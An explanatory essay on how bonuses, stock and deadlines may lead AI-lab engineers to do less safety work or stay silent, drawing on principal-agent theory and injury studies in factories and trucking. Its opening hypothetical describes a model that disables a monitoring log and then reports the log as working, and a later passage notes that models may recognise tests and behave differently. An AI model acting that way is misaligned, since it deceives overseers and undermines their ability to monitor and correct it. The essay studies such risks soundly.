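# Engineer incentive pay and the suppression of safety concerns in AI development

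## How can pay affect whether people act on danger?

Incentive pay is pay that depends on results, including piece rates, bonuses, company stock and the raises that come with promotion. Employers use it to get more or better work out of people. But in dangerous industries, the person best placed to notice a hazard may also earn more if the work continues. Economists and accident investigators have looked for this problem in mining, trucking, oil, aviation and finance. It may now also arise at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), where engineers commonly receive stock as part of their pay.

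### An engineer, a week before launch

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab is running the last tests on a model due for release in a week. In 4 of 200 trial runs, the model switches off a log that its operators use to monitor it, then reports that the log is working. This could be a fluke of the test or a sign of something the model will do when customers use it. The engineer will get a bonus if the model launches on time, and she has a promotion review in the autumn and company shares that she does not fully own yet.

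An engineer who suspects a fault in a model can press for a delay. This gives her time to find out whether the fault is real, and she avoids approving a model she doubts. But she and her teammates will probably lose their bonuses, and she won't be able to include the launch in her promotion case this year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a company which holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Because she owns shares in her employer, she would bear a small part of that loss.

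She can instead report the result to someone with authority over the launch and let them decide. This puts less of her pay at risk, since the launch may still go ahead, and it creates a record that she raised the concern. If the fault is real, she gets some credit. If the result turns out to be noise, she has taken up several days of a busy team's time when it could least spare them, and people may take her next warning less seriously.

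Or she can say nothing and keep the bonus, the launch on her record and the goodwill of her team. Her losses are harder to measure. She gives up her peace of mind, and she might lose her job if the model does harm and someone reviews the test files.

An engineer who raises a safety concern bears the consequences herself within weeks, while any harm from staying silent comes later, if at all, and falls mostly on other people. Pay is only part of the pressure to stay silent. On a flat salary she would still feel loyal to her team and fear looking foolish, so the important question is how much the bonus and shares add to that pressure.

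### Effort, silence and selection

The engineer found a reason to worry only because she ran 200 trials. With a bonus that depends on meeting a deadline and nobody checking how thorough her tests were, she might have run only 20. A 20-run test would miss a fault that shows up in 2% of runs about two times in three, while a 200-run test would miss it less than one time in fifty. This is the effort effect, in which incentive pay causes people to do less safety work. Economists explain it by the multitask problem, in which an employer can measure only some parts of a job, and rewarding those parts draws effort from the rest.

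The silence effect occurs when incentive pay causes people to withhold a safety concern they already have. In this case, the engineer runs all 200 trials and sees the four bad ones but does not report them, so the company does not get the knowledge it paid for.

The effort effect and the silence effect call for different remedies. Under the effort effect, staff aren't hiding any concerns, so a manager who asks for them will hear none. Extra testing achieves little under the silence effect, because the same people will withhold the new results too. Some behaviour is hard to classify. An engineer who sees four odd runs and skips the follow-up test has done less safety work, but she may have skipped it to avoid finding a concern she would have to report.

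Pay can also affect who joins a firm and who stays, an effect called selection. Lazear (1996) explains how this works for ordinary output in *Performance Pay and Productivity*. Under an hourly wage with a minimum standard, everyone earns the same and has no reason to exceed the standard, so the most able workers may do better at another firm. A piece rate lets them earn more by producing more, so more of them join and stay. When a firm switches to piece rates, its average output can therefore rise partly because its workforce has changed.

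Paying in stock may select employees for their beliefs as well as their ability. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, consider potential employees who disagree about a company's prospects. Optimists value its stock options more, so the company can save on wages by hiring them and paying in options. Options that employees would forfeit by leaving also make quitting expensive.

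Neither work is about safety, but the same reasoning applies. Someone who thinks a lab's models are dangerous may also think its shares are a bad bet and turn the job down. The person who takes the job looks at the same four runs and sincerely sees noise. She has not skipped any tests or withheld anything, but nobody acts on the warning. Stock has a less clear effect on people already employed. It may keep a worried engineer at the company, where she can still notice problems and object, but it may also give her more to lose by objecting. Selection can also favour safety if a lab's reputation for caution attracts cautious applicants.

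### Forms of pay

Forms of incentive pay differ in when the money arrives and in what can stop it or take it back.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Pay per unit produced | A driver earns 60 cents for every mile. |
| Production bonus | Extra pay for reaching an output target or a date | Each team member gets $10,000 if the model ships by 1 June. |
| Equity | Shares, options or stock units that an employee holds | An engineer has options to buy 1,000 shares at $10 each. |
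| Vesting | The schedule on which granted equity becomes the employee's own | A quarter of those options vests each year for four years. |
| Vesting cliff | A first period of employment during which no equity vests | With a one-year cliff, an engineer who leaves after eleven months takes nothing. |
| Deferral | Paying a bonus years later | A bank pays half of a 2026 bonus in 2029. |
| Clawback | Taking a bonus back if the work proves harmful | A trader repays a 2026 bonus when the deals behind it go bad in 2028. |

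The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Compensation Measures* counts piece rates, commissions and production bonuses as incentive pay, but classes profit-sharing and end-of-year bonuses as benefits. Official figures for incentive pay can therefore leave out much of what an engineer earns for results.

A stock option is a right to buy shares at a price fixed on the day it is granted. If that price is $10 and the shares rise to $25, exercising the option gains $15 per share; if they fall to $8, exercising it gains nothing. A restricted stock unit delivers the share itself once the employee has worked long enough or met a target, according to *Stock Options, Restricted Stock, Phantom Stock, Stock Appreciation Rights (SARs)*, from the US National Center for Employee Ownership. For most staff the condition is time. Awards that depend on performance goals are common for executives and unusual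 lower down, according to *Questions Employees Should Ask About Stock Awards*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator. The engineer's shares will therefore vest whatever she does about the test result, provided she still works there. Her decision could affect how much they are worth and whether she keeps the job.

Banks often defer part of an employee's pay and keep the right to reduce it before paying it out. Regulators call this reduction malus. The Financial Stability Board's *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024) uses "clawback" only for pay that has already vested or been paid out.

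### Personal safety and process safety

Safety engineers distinguish between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety is the prevention of individual injuries such as falls and cuts, which are frequent enough to count. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large failures such as explosions, which injury counts do not track. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, bases the distinction on the type of hazard. A worker can trip anywhere, whereas an escape of flammable gas comes from the processing itself and can kill many people at once. Most workplace injuries and deaths come from everyday hazards, so a company's injury rate mainly reflects how well it manages those. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2008) repeats his analogy that airlines worry about baggage handlers straining their backs, but no airline thinks that fewer strained backs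 make its flights safer.

An industry may have enough deaths in a year to calculate a meaningful rate, but a single site can go many years without one, so another year without a death is almost no evidence of whether the site is safe. Hopkins recommends counting more frequent events that can lead to disaster, such as leaks. But he warns that once pay depends on an indicator, people have a reason to manage the indicator itself. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on how many staff have had safety training can, in good conscience, shorten the course to get more people through it.

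The four bad runs look more like a leak than a strained back. They hurt nobody, but they may precede a major failure. Hopkins also observes that some warning signs are too unusual and ill-defined to use as indicators, although a company still has to act on them. Routine counts will miss such warnings, so management hears of one only if the person who saw it decides to mention it.

### How an alignment concern differs from an injury

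An alignment concern is a worry that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, or that people cannot reliably oversee it. On the first worry, Bengio and colleagues define a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The second worry is close to what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI means by loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's wording, which describes the risk of people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Both worries are about what a system tends to do or might do, whereas an injury is a past event with a date and a victim.

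That makes the concern hard to measure. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances like this about AI. More rigorous testing helps less than it would with a valve, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call such control-undermining behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They add that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. The engineer's 196 clean runs are therefore less reassuring than they look. Her four bad runs are also limited evidence of danger, because behaviour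 in a contrived setting may never occur outside it.

Competent colleagues can therefore disagree with her in good faith. Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first. A visible injury such as a broken arm does not cause this kind of disagreement. The dispute makes it harder for her to speak up, because she may be unable to prove her point to people she respects, and it makes silence easier to justify, even to herself.

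Any harm may also come late and be hard to trace, which weakens the threat of clawback. In an invented example, the engineer's bonus is $40,000 and the company can reclaim it for three years. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that the fault is real and does harm, and a one in four chance that anyone would trace such harm to this launch within three years. Her expected loss from keeping quiet is then 1/10 × 1/4 × $40,000, or $1,000, while a delay would lose her the whole $40,000.

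A miner who hurries the roof supports risks his own life, so he has a reason to be careful regardless of how he is paid. An AI engineer often lacks that reason, because most of the harms she might plausibly be weighing would fall on third parties. The difference is one of degree, since a refinery explosion can also kill the neighbours, and the worst AI scenarios would harm the engineer along with everyone else.

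### What would count as evidence

To show that pay suppresses concerns, a researcher has to establish that someone had a concern, held it back, and would have spoken under a different pay arrangement. Test files, private messages and later testimony can settle the first two points. The third requires a comparison, and finding that highly paid or stock-rich employees raise fewer concerns is not enough, because they may never have worried much. *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, by Guiteras and Jack, addresses the same problem with output, where a link between pay and productivity could reflect either incentives or selection. Workers revealed the lowest piece rate they would accept, and the researchers then varied the actual rate at random. Among workers with the same minimum, any difference in output linked to the rate is an effect of the rate.

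AI labs are unlikely to assign launch bonuses at random, but vesting dates could provide weaker evidence. If the same employees raise more concerns in the months after a large block of stock vests than in the months before, money is a plausible reason. Another possible reason is that people tend to leave after a vesting date, and people who are about to leave speak more freely. The effect of pay on effort is easier to study because skipped tests and shortened test periods show up in the company's records.

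Silence about safety concerns mostly leaves no record. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, summarising a 2014 review by the researcher Morrison, defines silence as holding back input that one has, so an employee who has no concern to raise does not count as silent. An employee who withholds a concern looks the same from outside as one who has none. Counting reports does not solve the problem, because a fall in the number of concerns could mean a safer product, less testing or more withholding. *Employee voice*, an article from CIPD, the British professional body for personnel managers, adds that people who speak up on some issues may still keep others back. A company could therefore receive many reports and still not hear about the one result that would stop a launch.

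Even a frank interview may not show how much pay influenced an engineer's silence. In Morrison's account, people decide whether to speak partly by judging whether it will do any good, so an engineer who expects her managers to launch regardless may stay quiet without thinking about her bonus. Another engineer who has persuaded herself that four runs in 200 are noise will truthfully tell an interviewer that she had no concern to raise, even if her bonus helped persuade her.

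## Why does rewarding output draw effort away from safety?

An engineer who spends an hour testing a model has one less hour to finish it, so paying her only for finishing gives her a reason to test less. In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr called this kind of mistake the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, and urged organisations to reward the behaviour they want. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward system that looks inconsistent can be a sensible compromise.

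*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models when rewarding output does damage and how large the reward should be. It begins with critics of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores, who feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the tests. The same reasoning applies to a worker who has to produce things and also keep them safe. The model explains why the worker would put less effort into safety, but not why they would keep quiet about safety concerns.

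### The model, step by step

A worker puts effort e1 into output and effort e2 into safety. The cost to her, in fatigue and lost time, is

½(e1² + e2²) + g·e1·e2

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last. The number g lies between −1 and 1. Economists call the two tasks substitutes if g is positive, which means work on one makes the other harder, and complements if g is negative, which means it makes the other easier.

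She earns a fixed salary plus b for each unit of measured output. Nobody pays her for safety, but she cares about it, and s is the amount of money that one unit of safety effort is worth to her. Her salary is the same whatever she does, so she chooses e1 and e2 to make this as large as possible:

b·e1 + s·e2 − ½(e1² + e2²) − g·e1·e2

She adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings in. That gives two equations:

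e1 + g·e2 = b

e2 + g·e1 = s

The second equation gives e2 = s − g·e1. Putting this into the first gives e1·(1 − g²) = b − g·s, and therefore

e1 = (b − g·s)/(1 − g²)

e2 = (s − g·b)/(1 − g²)

The term −g·b in the last line represents the multitask problem. When the tasks are substitutes, every increase in the output reward b lowers safety effort, even though the reward isn't tied to safety. The table keeps s at 1 and raises b under both kinds of link.

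| Output reward b | Output effort, g = 0.5 | Safety effort, g = 0.5 | Output effort, g = −0.5 | Safety effort, g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

With g = 0.5, doubling the reward triples output effort and ends safety work. The worker cares about safety as much in the bottom row as in the top one, but she stops working on it because the extra output work makes each hour of safety work more tiring, and her concern is no longer enough to motivate her.

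With g = −0.5, the same pay rise increases safety effort by a third. A good set of automatic tests, for example, finds dangerous behaviour and also saves the engineer time later by catching ordinary bugs that would have held up the launch. Nuclear power may be another case, because much of the maintenance that keeps a reactor safe also keeps it running. The engineer who builds the tests can also have safety work that only delays the release, such as a final week of repeated trial runs.

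### The best reward when nobody can measure safety

An employer who knows this will hold the output reward down. How far depends on four more quantities. B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of one more unit of output effort and one more unit of safety effort, respectively. Luck also affects the worker's measured output, and v is the variance, or spread, that it adds. Her risk aversion, r, is how strongly she dislikes an uncertain income. An uncertain bonus costs her the equivalent of ½·r·v·b² in money, which the employer has to make up in salary.

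Suppose the employer raises b slightly. Output effort rises by 1/(1 − g²) for each unit of the increase, and each unit of it brings a net gain of B1 − b, since b is what the last unit of effort costs the worker. Safety effort changes by −g/(1 − g²), and each unit lost costs the employer B2. (The worker loses nothing on that last unit, because its value to her just matched its cost.) The cost of risk rises by r·v·b. The employer should stop when the gains equal the losses:

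(B1 − b − g·B2)/(1 − g²) = r·v·b

Solving for b gives

b = (B1 − g·B2)/(1 + r·v·(1 − g²))

which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula applied to this cost function. If B1 and B2 are both 2, g is 0.5 and luck plays no part, the best reward is 1, half of what output is worth. If r·v is 1, it falls to 0.57. If safety effort is worth 4, the best reward is zero however precisely the employer can measure output. In general it reaches zero when g·B2 is at least as large as B1. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative number, a charge for producing, which would fail wherever a worker can simply produce less.

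This is the argument for a flat salary, but it needs one more assumption. The worker in the equations gets no satisfaction from output, so she would produce nothing without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that people like working up to a point and will divide that work between tasks however their employer asks. They also assume that effort on different tasks is fully interchangeable. Under these assumptions, a flat salary gets the employer some work on both tasks, whereas any bonus for the measured task, however small, draws all the effort to it.

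They use this to explain why contracts for remodelling a home seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt the owner's life. Commercial construction contracts often do include one. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder cannot sacrifice quality for speed. Homeowners cannot easily do that, so they are better off with a fixed price. They concede that the reason may instead be that homeowners change their plans so often that a completion date would soon stop being binding.

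Pay at fast-food chains also fits the model. A franchisee, who owns the restaurant, keeps at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the salaried manager of an otherwise similar restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit reward for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the franchisee already has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value, but a manager on commission might neglect it. This is evidence that employers take the problem seriously, though it doesn't show how much harm a bonus would do.

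### Promotion as a reward for what reviewers can see

An employer can pay a flat salary and still reward output strongly through promotion. Holmstrom set out the theory of these career concerns in a 1982 paper, republished in 1999. Nobody knows exactly how able a worker is, so employers judge her by her results, and she works harder now to look more able later. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors, which left the results qualitatively the same. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, describe the worker as trying to manipulate the market's assessment of her future productivity. Her incentives therefore depend on how her present actions reach the people assessing her.

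Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, extend this to a job with two tasks, using the same cost function as above. In their example, a hospital can pay a doctor for the number of patients she treats, but it cannot write the quality of her treatment into a contract. Other hospitals still hear about that quality through professional networks, so good treatment helps her career even though it earns no bonus.

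Promotion fits easily into the earlier equations. Let c1 be what a unit of output effort adds to the worker's career prospects, and c2 what a unit of safety effort adds. Then b + c1 takes the place of b, s + c2 takes the place of s, and safety effort becomes

e2 = (s + c2 − g·(b + c1))/(1 − g²)

The prospect of promotion therefore increases safety effort only if c2 is greater than g·c1. When g is 0.5, reviewers have to give a unit of safety effort more than half the credit they give a unit of output effort. In the top row of the table, safety effort is 0.67. If reviewers give output a credit of 0.8 and safety a credit of 0.1, safety effort falls to 0.27, even with the same bonus.

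Kaarbøe and Olsen also calculate that the best bonus rate for a worker who doesn't mind risk is b = B1 − c1 − g·(B2 − c2). An employer who promotes people mainly for visible output should therefore pay a smaller bonus for it, because the prospect of promotion already rewards that output.

They also find a case in which the employer does best to give up on the unmeasured task. In their model, career prospects are the worker's only motive for doing it. If output and safety effort are equally valuable and g is 0.5, this case arises when the motive is below about 42% of safety's value. Cutting the output bonus would then gain too little safety to make up for the lost production, so the employer rewards output fully and accepts no safety effort. The homeowner's case comes out differently because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worthless. A company deciding whether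 to pay for output has to judge which case it is in, and it may choose to neglect safety work if it expects that to cause only occasional losses.

Dividing the work between people can strengthen the career motive for doing safety work well. When one person is responsible for both output and safety, outsiders can judge her ability by her output and pay less attention to her safety work. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that someone responsible only for the unmeasured task has more to gain from doing it well, because outsiders have less other evidence of her ability. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

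Specialists still need people who can recognise good work. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) models government officials and finds that pursuing several missions weakens their career incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing. An engineer whose job is to make a model "good and safe" faces a similar problem. If the launch goes well, outsiders can see that she shipped a model, but they can't tell how much time she spent making it safe.

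### Why a deadline bonus pulls hardest near the date

A piece rate pays the same for every unit, whenever the worker produces it. Holmstrom and Milgrom found, in earlier work that their 1991 paper summarises, that a worker on such a contract, in a job where results build up steadily, does best to keep her effort constant, however the month has gone so far. But if she is paid a lump sum for meeting a deadline, the value of saving an hour depends on how much it improves her chance of meeting it.

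Suppose an engineer gets $10,000 if a model launches on time, and she can bring the finish forward by one day by skipping a day of tests. The forecast has the team finishing exactly on the date, so it has an even chance. With 100 working days left, the forecast is typically wrong by about five days either way. Skipping a day of tests then raises the chance of success from 50% to about 58%, which is worth $800 to her. With four days left, the forecast is typically wrong by only one day. Skipping the same tests now raises the chance from 50% to about 84%, which is worth $3,400. (The figures assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve.)

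A deadline bonus gives a team little reason to skip tests when doing so is unlikely to change whether it meets the deadline. A team that is certain to finish early gains nothing by skipping them. If a team is four days behind with four days left, skipping one day of tests is worth almost nothing, but skipping four days would restore an even chance of meeting the deadline and be worth about $5,000. The bonus can therefore make a late team more willing to drop a whole round of tests than to trim it.

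The timing also affects which work suffers. Final safety tests need a nearly finished model, so they happen when the bonus gives engineers the strongest incentive to finish, and earlier delays have often used up the spare time. A promotion review with a fixed date can create the same pressure if only launches before the review count.

### Pride, colleagues and long employment

Professional pride is part of s in the model. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016), which derives the same two effort formulas, includes several motives in this term, among them a dislike of selling harmful products, fear of stigma and the risk of personal legal liability. A strong enough sense of duty can cancel the effect of a bonus. When g is 0.5, s has to rise by 0.5 for every increase of 1 in b to keep safety effort the same. In the equations s is fixed, but real bonuses may change it. If staff take a large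 launch bonus as a sign that the company doesn't value caution, s falls as b rises, and safety effort falls further than in the table.

Employers can also change things other than pay. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes much of the accounting research since Kerr for reducing reward systems to incentive pay and no longer looking at the other ways companies influence behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can include some of these. An employer can forbid competing activities instead of paying people to avoid them, and a rule that no model ships without 200 test runs would keep safety effort up whatever the bonus. But the rule would guarantee only the number of runs, and their quality would still depend on the engineer.

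Colleagues can often see carelessness that a manager cannot. If they think less of an engineer who skips tests, or mention it when she applies for another job, they raise s or c2. They are less useful as monitors when they share a launch bonus with her, because her extra week of testing then costs them money too.

Long employment helps in a similar way. A manager who can't measure an employee's care this month may still learn about it over several years and reward it with raises or trust. This works only if the employee stays long enough and careless work comes to light while the manager can still trace it to her.

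### Competition for talent

An employer that understands the multitask problem may still be unable to keep its bonuses low. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, some workers are more productive than others, and firms cannot tell in advance which ones. Lazear explained that pay for output attracts more able workers, so a firm can attract only the productive ones by combining a high reward for output with a low salary. Its rivals then have to offer something similar or lose their best people. Each firm ignores the harm it does by pushing the others towards higher bonuses and less unmeasured work.

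With the quadratic cost function, if B1 and B2 stay at 2, g at 0.5 and s at 1, and luck is left out, the best reward is 1 and safety effort is 0.67. Now suppose productive workers produce one more unit than others for the same effort and make up less than half the workforce. Under perfect competition, their reward in Bénabou and Tirole's solution rises to about 1.69, which cuts their safety effort to about 0.21. The less productive workers keep the reward of 1, so safety effort falls only among the people firms most want to hire.

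Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, gave a similar account to the US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis. He said banks copied each other's pay because they feared their people would leave, and he guessed that managing risk had become less important at many companies. Bénabou and Tirole offer the same explanation for why firms make little use of deferred pay and clawbacks. Each firm would like to use them more, but would risk losing people to rivals that don't.

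In the model, the effect of competition depends on how workers differ. If they are equally productive but some care more about the unmeasured task, competition is helpful or harmless. It is also more efficient than a single dominant employer when the two tasks are complements. The harmful case therefore fits an industry where firms compete for exceptional producers, talent is hard to judge before hiring, and safety work slows production.

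### What changes when the hazard is rare

One solution to the multitask problem is to measure safety and pay for it too, but this becomes much harder as accidents become rarer. Suppose careful work halves the annual chance of an explosion, and an employer wants to make that work worth $1,000 a year to an employee by fining her if one happens. If the chance falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, a fine of $20,000 is enough. If it falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the fine has to be $2 million, which few employees could pay.

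Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives the rewards an employer should set. If luck affects the safety measure but not output, and v2 is the variance it adds, the best safety reward is B2/(1 + r·v2) and the best output reward is B1 − g·B2·r·v2/(1 + r·v2). With B1 and B2 at 2, g at 0.5 and r·v2 at 1, the best rewards are 1 for safety and 1.5 for output. If the measure is a count of accidents, a hazard nine times rarer has roughly nine times the variance for the same effort. The best rewards then fall to 0.2 and 1.1, even though safety is worth as much as before. An employer who cuts the safety reward to 0.2 but still pays 1.5 for output rewards safety weakly and also draws more effort away from it than the best output reward would.

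The rarity of accidents also weakens several of the other protections. A manager may wait decades for an accident to show who was careless, and by then the people responsible have left. Reviewers see the same clean record from careful and careless staff, so c2 is small unless they look at the work itself. The tasks are also less likely to be complements. Maintenance that prevents weekly breakdowns raises output, but a precaution against a once-in-a-century explosion usually takes time without doing so.

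Safety effort then depends mainly on s, the worker's own concern, and on whether anyone competent inspects her work before something goes wrong. Her concern may fade after years without an accident. The employer may also misjudge B2. A company that has never had a disaster can easily set it too low, and even a company that estimates it accurately will leave out harm to other people unless the law makes it pay. Bénabou and Tirole add this outside harm to their model and find that it makes overpaying for output more damaging; the bonus that is best for the company is then already too high for everyone else.

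## Do workers paid by output have more accidents?

Workers paid by output have more accidents in most studies, but few can show that pay is the cause. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that workmen on generous piece rates tend to overwork and ruin their health within a few years. Researchers have since looked for such harm among loggers, factory workers, truck drivers and others, usually by counting injuries or crashes.

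Johansson, Rask and Stenberg (2010) reviewed 31 studies of piece rates, mainly in transport, textiles and forestry, and 27 of them found harm to workers' health or safety. Albæk, Jeppesen and Viinholt (2022), in *PROTOCOL*, their plan for a stricter review, explain that this count is weaker evidence than it looks because the earlier reviewers do not seem to have considered whether a study had a control group. One study of construction accidents had none, and another compared textile workers, half of them on piece rates, with administrative staff, whose jobs differ in far more than pay. Johansson and colleagues also did not combine the results into an overall estimate, so employers cannot use the review to estimate how much harm to expect.

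Swedish forestry allows a more direct comparison, because loggers there moved from piece rates to hourly pay. *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (Bender, Green and Heywood, 2012) reports that Sundström-Frisk (1984) found significantly higher accident rates under piece rates. But this compares one period with another, so any improvements in saws, training or protective clothing around the time the pay changed could also have reduced accidents. The paper also cites a five-year medical study of fertilizer workers in India, in which those on piece rates had more frequent and more severe accidents than similar workers on time rates.

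### Injuries among European workers

To get evidence from more than one trade, Bender and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, which covers workers' pay arrangements, hazards and work-related injuries. Just over 13% of the 34,044 private-sector employees in their sample, interviewed in 2000 or 2005, received piece rates or similar productivity payments. Among the employees who received these payments, 14.4% reported an injury, compared with 7.5% of the others.

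Part of that gap reflects the kind of job that pays by the piece, so the researchers compared workers of the same age and sex in the same country and year. For manual workers, they also controlled for occupation, industry, working hours, speed of work, repetitive tasks and nine physical hazards, such as heavy loads and smoke.

| Group | Controls | Extra risk of injury on piece rates (percentage points) |
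|---|---|---|
| All workers | Basic | Just over 5 |
| Manual workers | Basic | Nearly 7 |
| Non-manual workers | Basic | 1.4 |
| Male manual workers | Full | 6.8 |
| Female manual workers | Full | 4.6 |
| Manual workers who set their own pace and order of tasks | Full | 8.1 |
| Other manual workers | Full | 4.2 |

Five points is a large difference when only 8.4% of the whole sample reported an injury. The last two rows are the best sign that pay affects behaviour. The extra risk in piece-rate jobs was about twice as large for workers who could choose how to do their work. If these jobs were simply more dangerous, that choice should not make much difference to the extra risk.

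Controlling for speed and long hours barely changed the estimate, which suggests that hurrying does not fully explain why piece-rate workers are injured more often. Bender and colleagues note that a piece rate pays nothing for maintaining a machine, taking a break or going to the infirmary with a minor complaint. Workers who skip these things may get hurt more often at any speed. This is the multitask problem in a factory, although the survey cannot show which precautions workers skipped.

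Other kinds of incentive pay did not show the same pattern. Workers with profit-sharing reported fewer injuries, perhaps because of the kinds of job that offer it. Group bonuses were weakly linked to injury among manual workers, but the link disappeared with controls for job characteristics.

To deal with hidden differences between jobs, they also used a statistical technique called an instrumental variable. Employers prefer to pay by the piece where they can check quality easily, so jobs with precise quality standards are more likely to have piece rates. If those standards don't themselves affect injuries, researchers can use them to isolate differences in how workers are paid that are unrelated to danger. The link between piece rates and injury remained strong. But the assumption is hard to verify, since working to fine tolerances may itself make a job safer or more dangerous.

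The main weakness is that the survey has only one interview per person, so it cannot separate workers who become careless on piece rates from careless workers who choose piece-rate jobs.

### Following the same workers

In *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, Artz and Heywood (2015) followed US workers through six waves of a national survey between 1988 and 2000, which gave them 36,900 yearly observations. They compared years in which a worker received piece rates, performance bonuses or both with years in which the same worker received neither.

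Suppose Ann has a 4% chance of injury in any year and Bob, who is reckless, has a 12% chance, however they are paid. If Bob takes a piece-rate job and Ann an hourly one, a survey will show an eight-point gap that pay did not cause. Worker fixed effects remove this gap by comparing Bob only with himself in other years. This controls for any constant trait, such as a lasting taste for risk, even if nobody has measured it.

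Bob may also have left an hourly job in a warehouse for a piece-rate job in a sawmill. The saws would then raise his risk, and an estimate using only worker fixed effects would wrongly count that increase as an effect of his pay. Artz and Heywood therefore also used a separate fixed effect for each pairing of a worker with an employer. This compares Bob's years at the sawmill with and without piece rates, so lasting differences between employers don't affect the estimate either.

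They found that injury risk rises substantially when blue-collar workers go onto piece rates and bonuses. This is better evidence of cause than the European survey, but it isn't conclusive, because fixed effects cannot remove the influence of something that changes at the same time as pay. The sawmill might introduce piece rates just as orders surge, or move Bob to a more dangerous machine when it changes his pay.

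DeVaro and Heywood (2017) made a similar comparison in *Performance Pay and Work-Related Health Problems*, using data on UK establishments from 2004 and 2011. They found more ailments of the bones, muscles and joints where employers used individual performance pay, even after accounting for lasting differences between establishments. These ailments appeared to reduce financial performance, but performance pay still raised it overall. An employer could therefore know about the ailments and still have a financial reason to keep the scheme. Because the data follow workplaces rather than individual workers, some of the change in ailments could come from new staff whom the scheme attracted.

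### Pay per mile in trucking

Trucking is a closer parallel to AI development than factory piece work is, because truck drivers endanger strangers as well as themselves, while factory workers mostly endanger themselves. In the United States, crashes of tractor-trailers and similar trucks killed about 500 truck drivers and about 2,800 people in other vehicles each year between 2016 and 2021, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). Almost all long-distance drivers who haul full truckloads are paid a piece rate, usually by the mile.

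Monaco and Williams (2000) compared mileage pay with hourly pay in a survey of 537 drivers. Drivers paid by the hour were about 10% less likely to have had a crash, and among those paid by the mile, crashes became less likely as the rate per mile rose. The drivers reported their own crashes, and the few paid by the hour may work for better-run companies.

The second finding is hard to reconcile with the simple multitask model, in which a higher reward for output draws more effort away from safety. So is the result of a large pay rise at the trucking company J.B. Hunt. In February 1997 the company raised wages by an average of 39.1%, mainly by paying more per mile. Belzer, Rodríguez and Sedo (2002) compared the 13 months before the company announced the rise with the 13 months after it took effect, and found that the higher rate was associated with about half as many crashes.

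J.B. Hunt used to hire beginners and train them, but the new rate attracted experienced drivers, who crash less. *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006) therefore looked at drivers who worked there under both pay levels. Their crashes also fell, even after the researchers controlled for experience. Other changes could still explain part of the fall. The National Academies committee notes that the company had a stated policy of keeping only its safest existing drivers and may have changed other practices at the same time.

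One possible explanation is that higher pay lets drivers stop sooner. Belzer and Quinlan, in *The economics of occupational health and safety*, argue that drivers work until they have earned enough to pay their bills, so a low rate keeps them on the road when they are tired. In an analysis by Belzer and Sedo (2018), the best-paid drivers worked about 60 hours a week, while drivers earning roughly 18% less per mile worked about 70. But their model explains only a small part of the variation in hours. In a randomised experiment with bicycle couriers, Fehr and Goette (2007) raised the piece rate by 25% for four weeks, and only some couriers reduced their effort after reaching a certain income for the day.

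Higher pay also makes a job more costly to lose. A driver who earns well above what other companies offer has a reason to avoid a crash that could get him fired, even if he also earns more for each extra mile. High pay can therefore reduce the risk of accidents even where tying pay to output raises it.

### Unpaid waiting

Truck drivers paid by the mile earn mileage pay only while the truck is moving. In a survey from the late 1990s, drivers spent an average of 5.7 hours of their latest trip waiting and another 2.3 hours on work other than driving. Most non-union truckload drivers earn nothing for that time. Belzer and Quinlan estimate that the average long-distance driver has 20 to 25 unpaid hours a week. A driver who loses half a day at a warehouse can make up the lost pay only by driving faster or longer.

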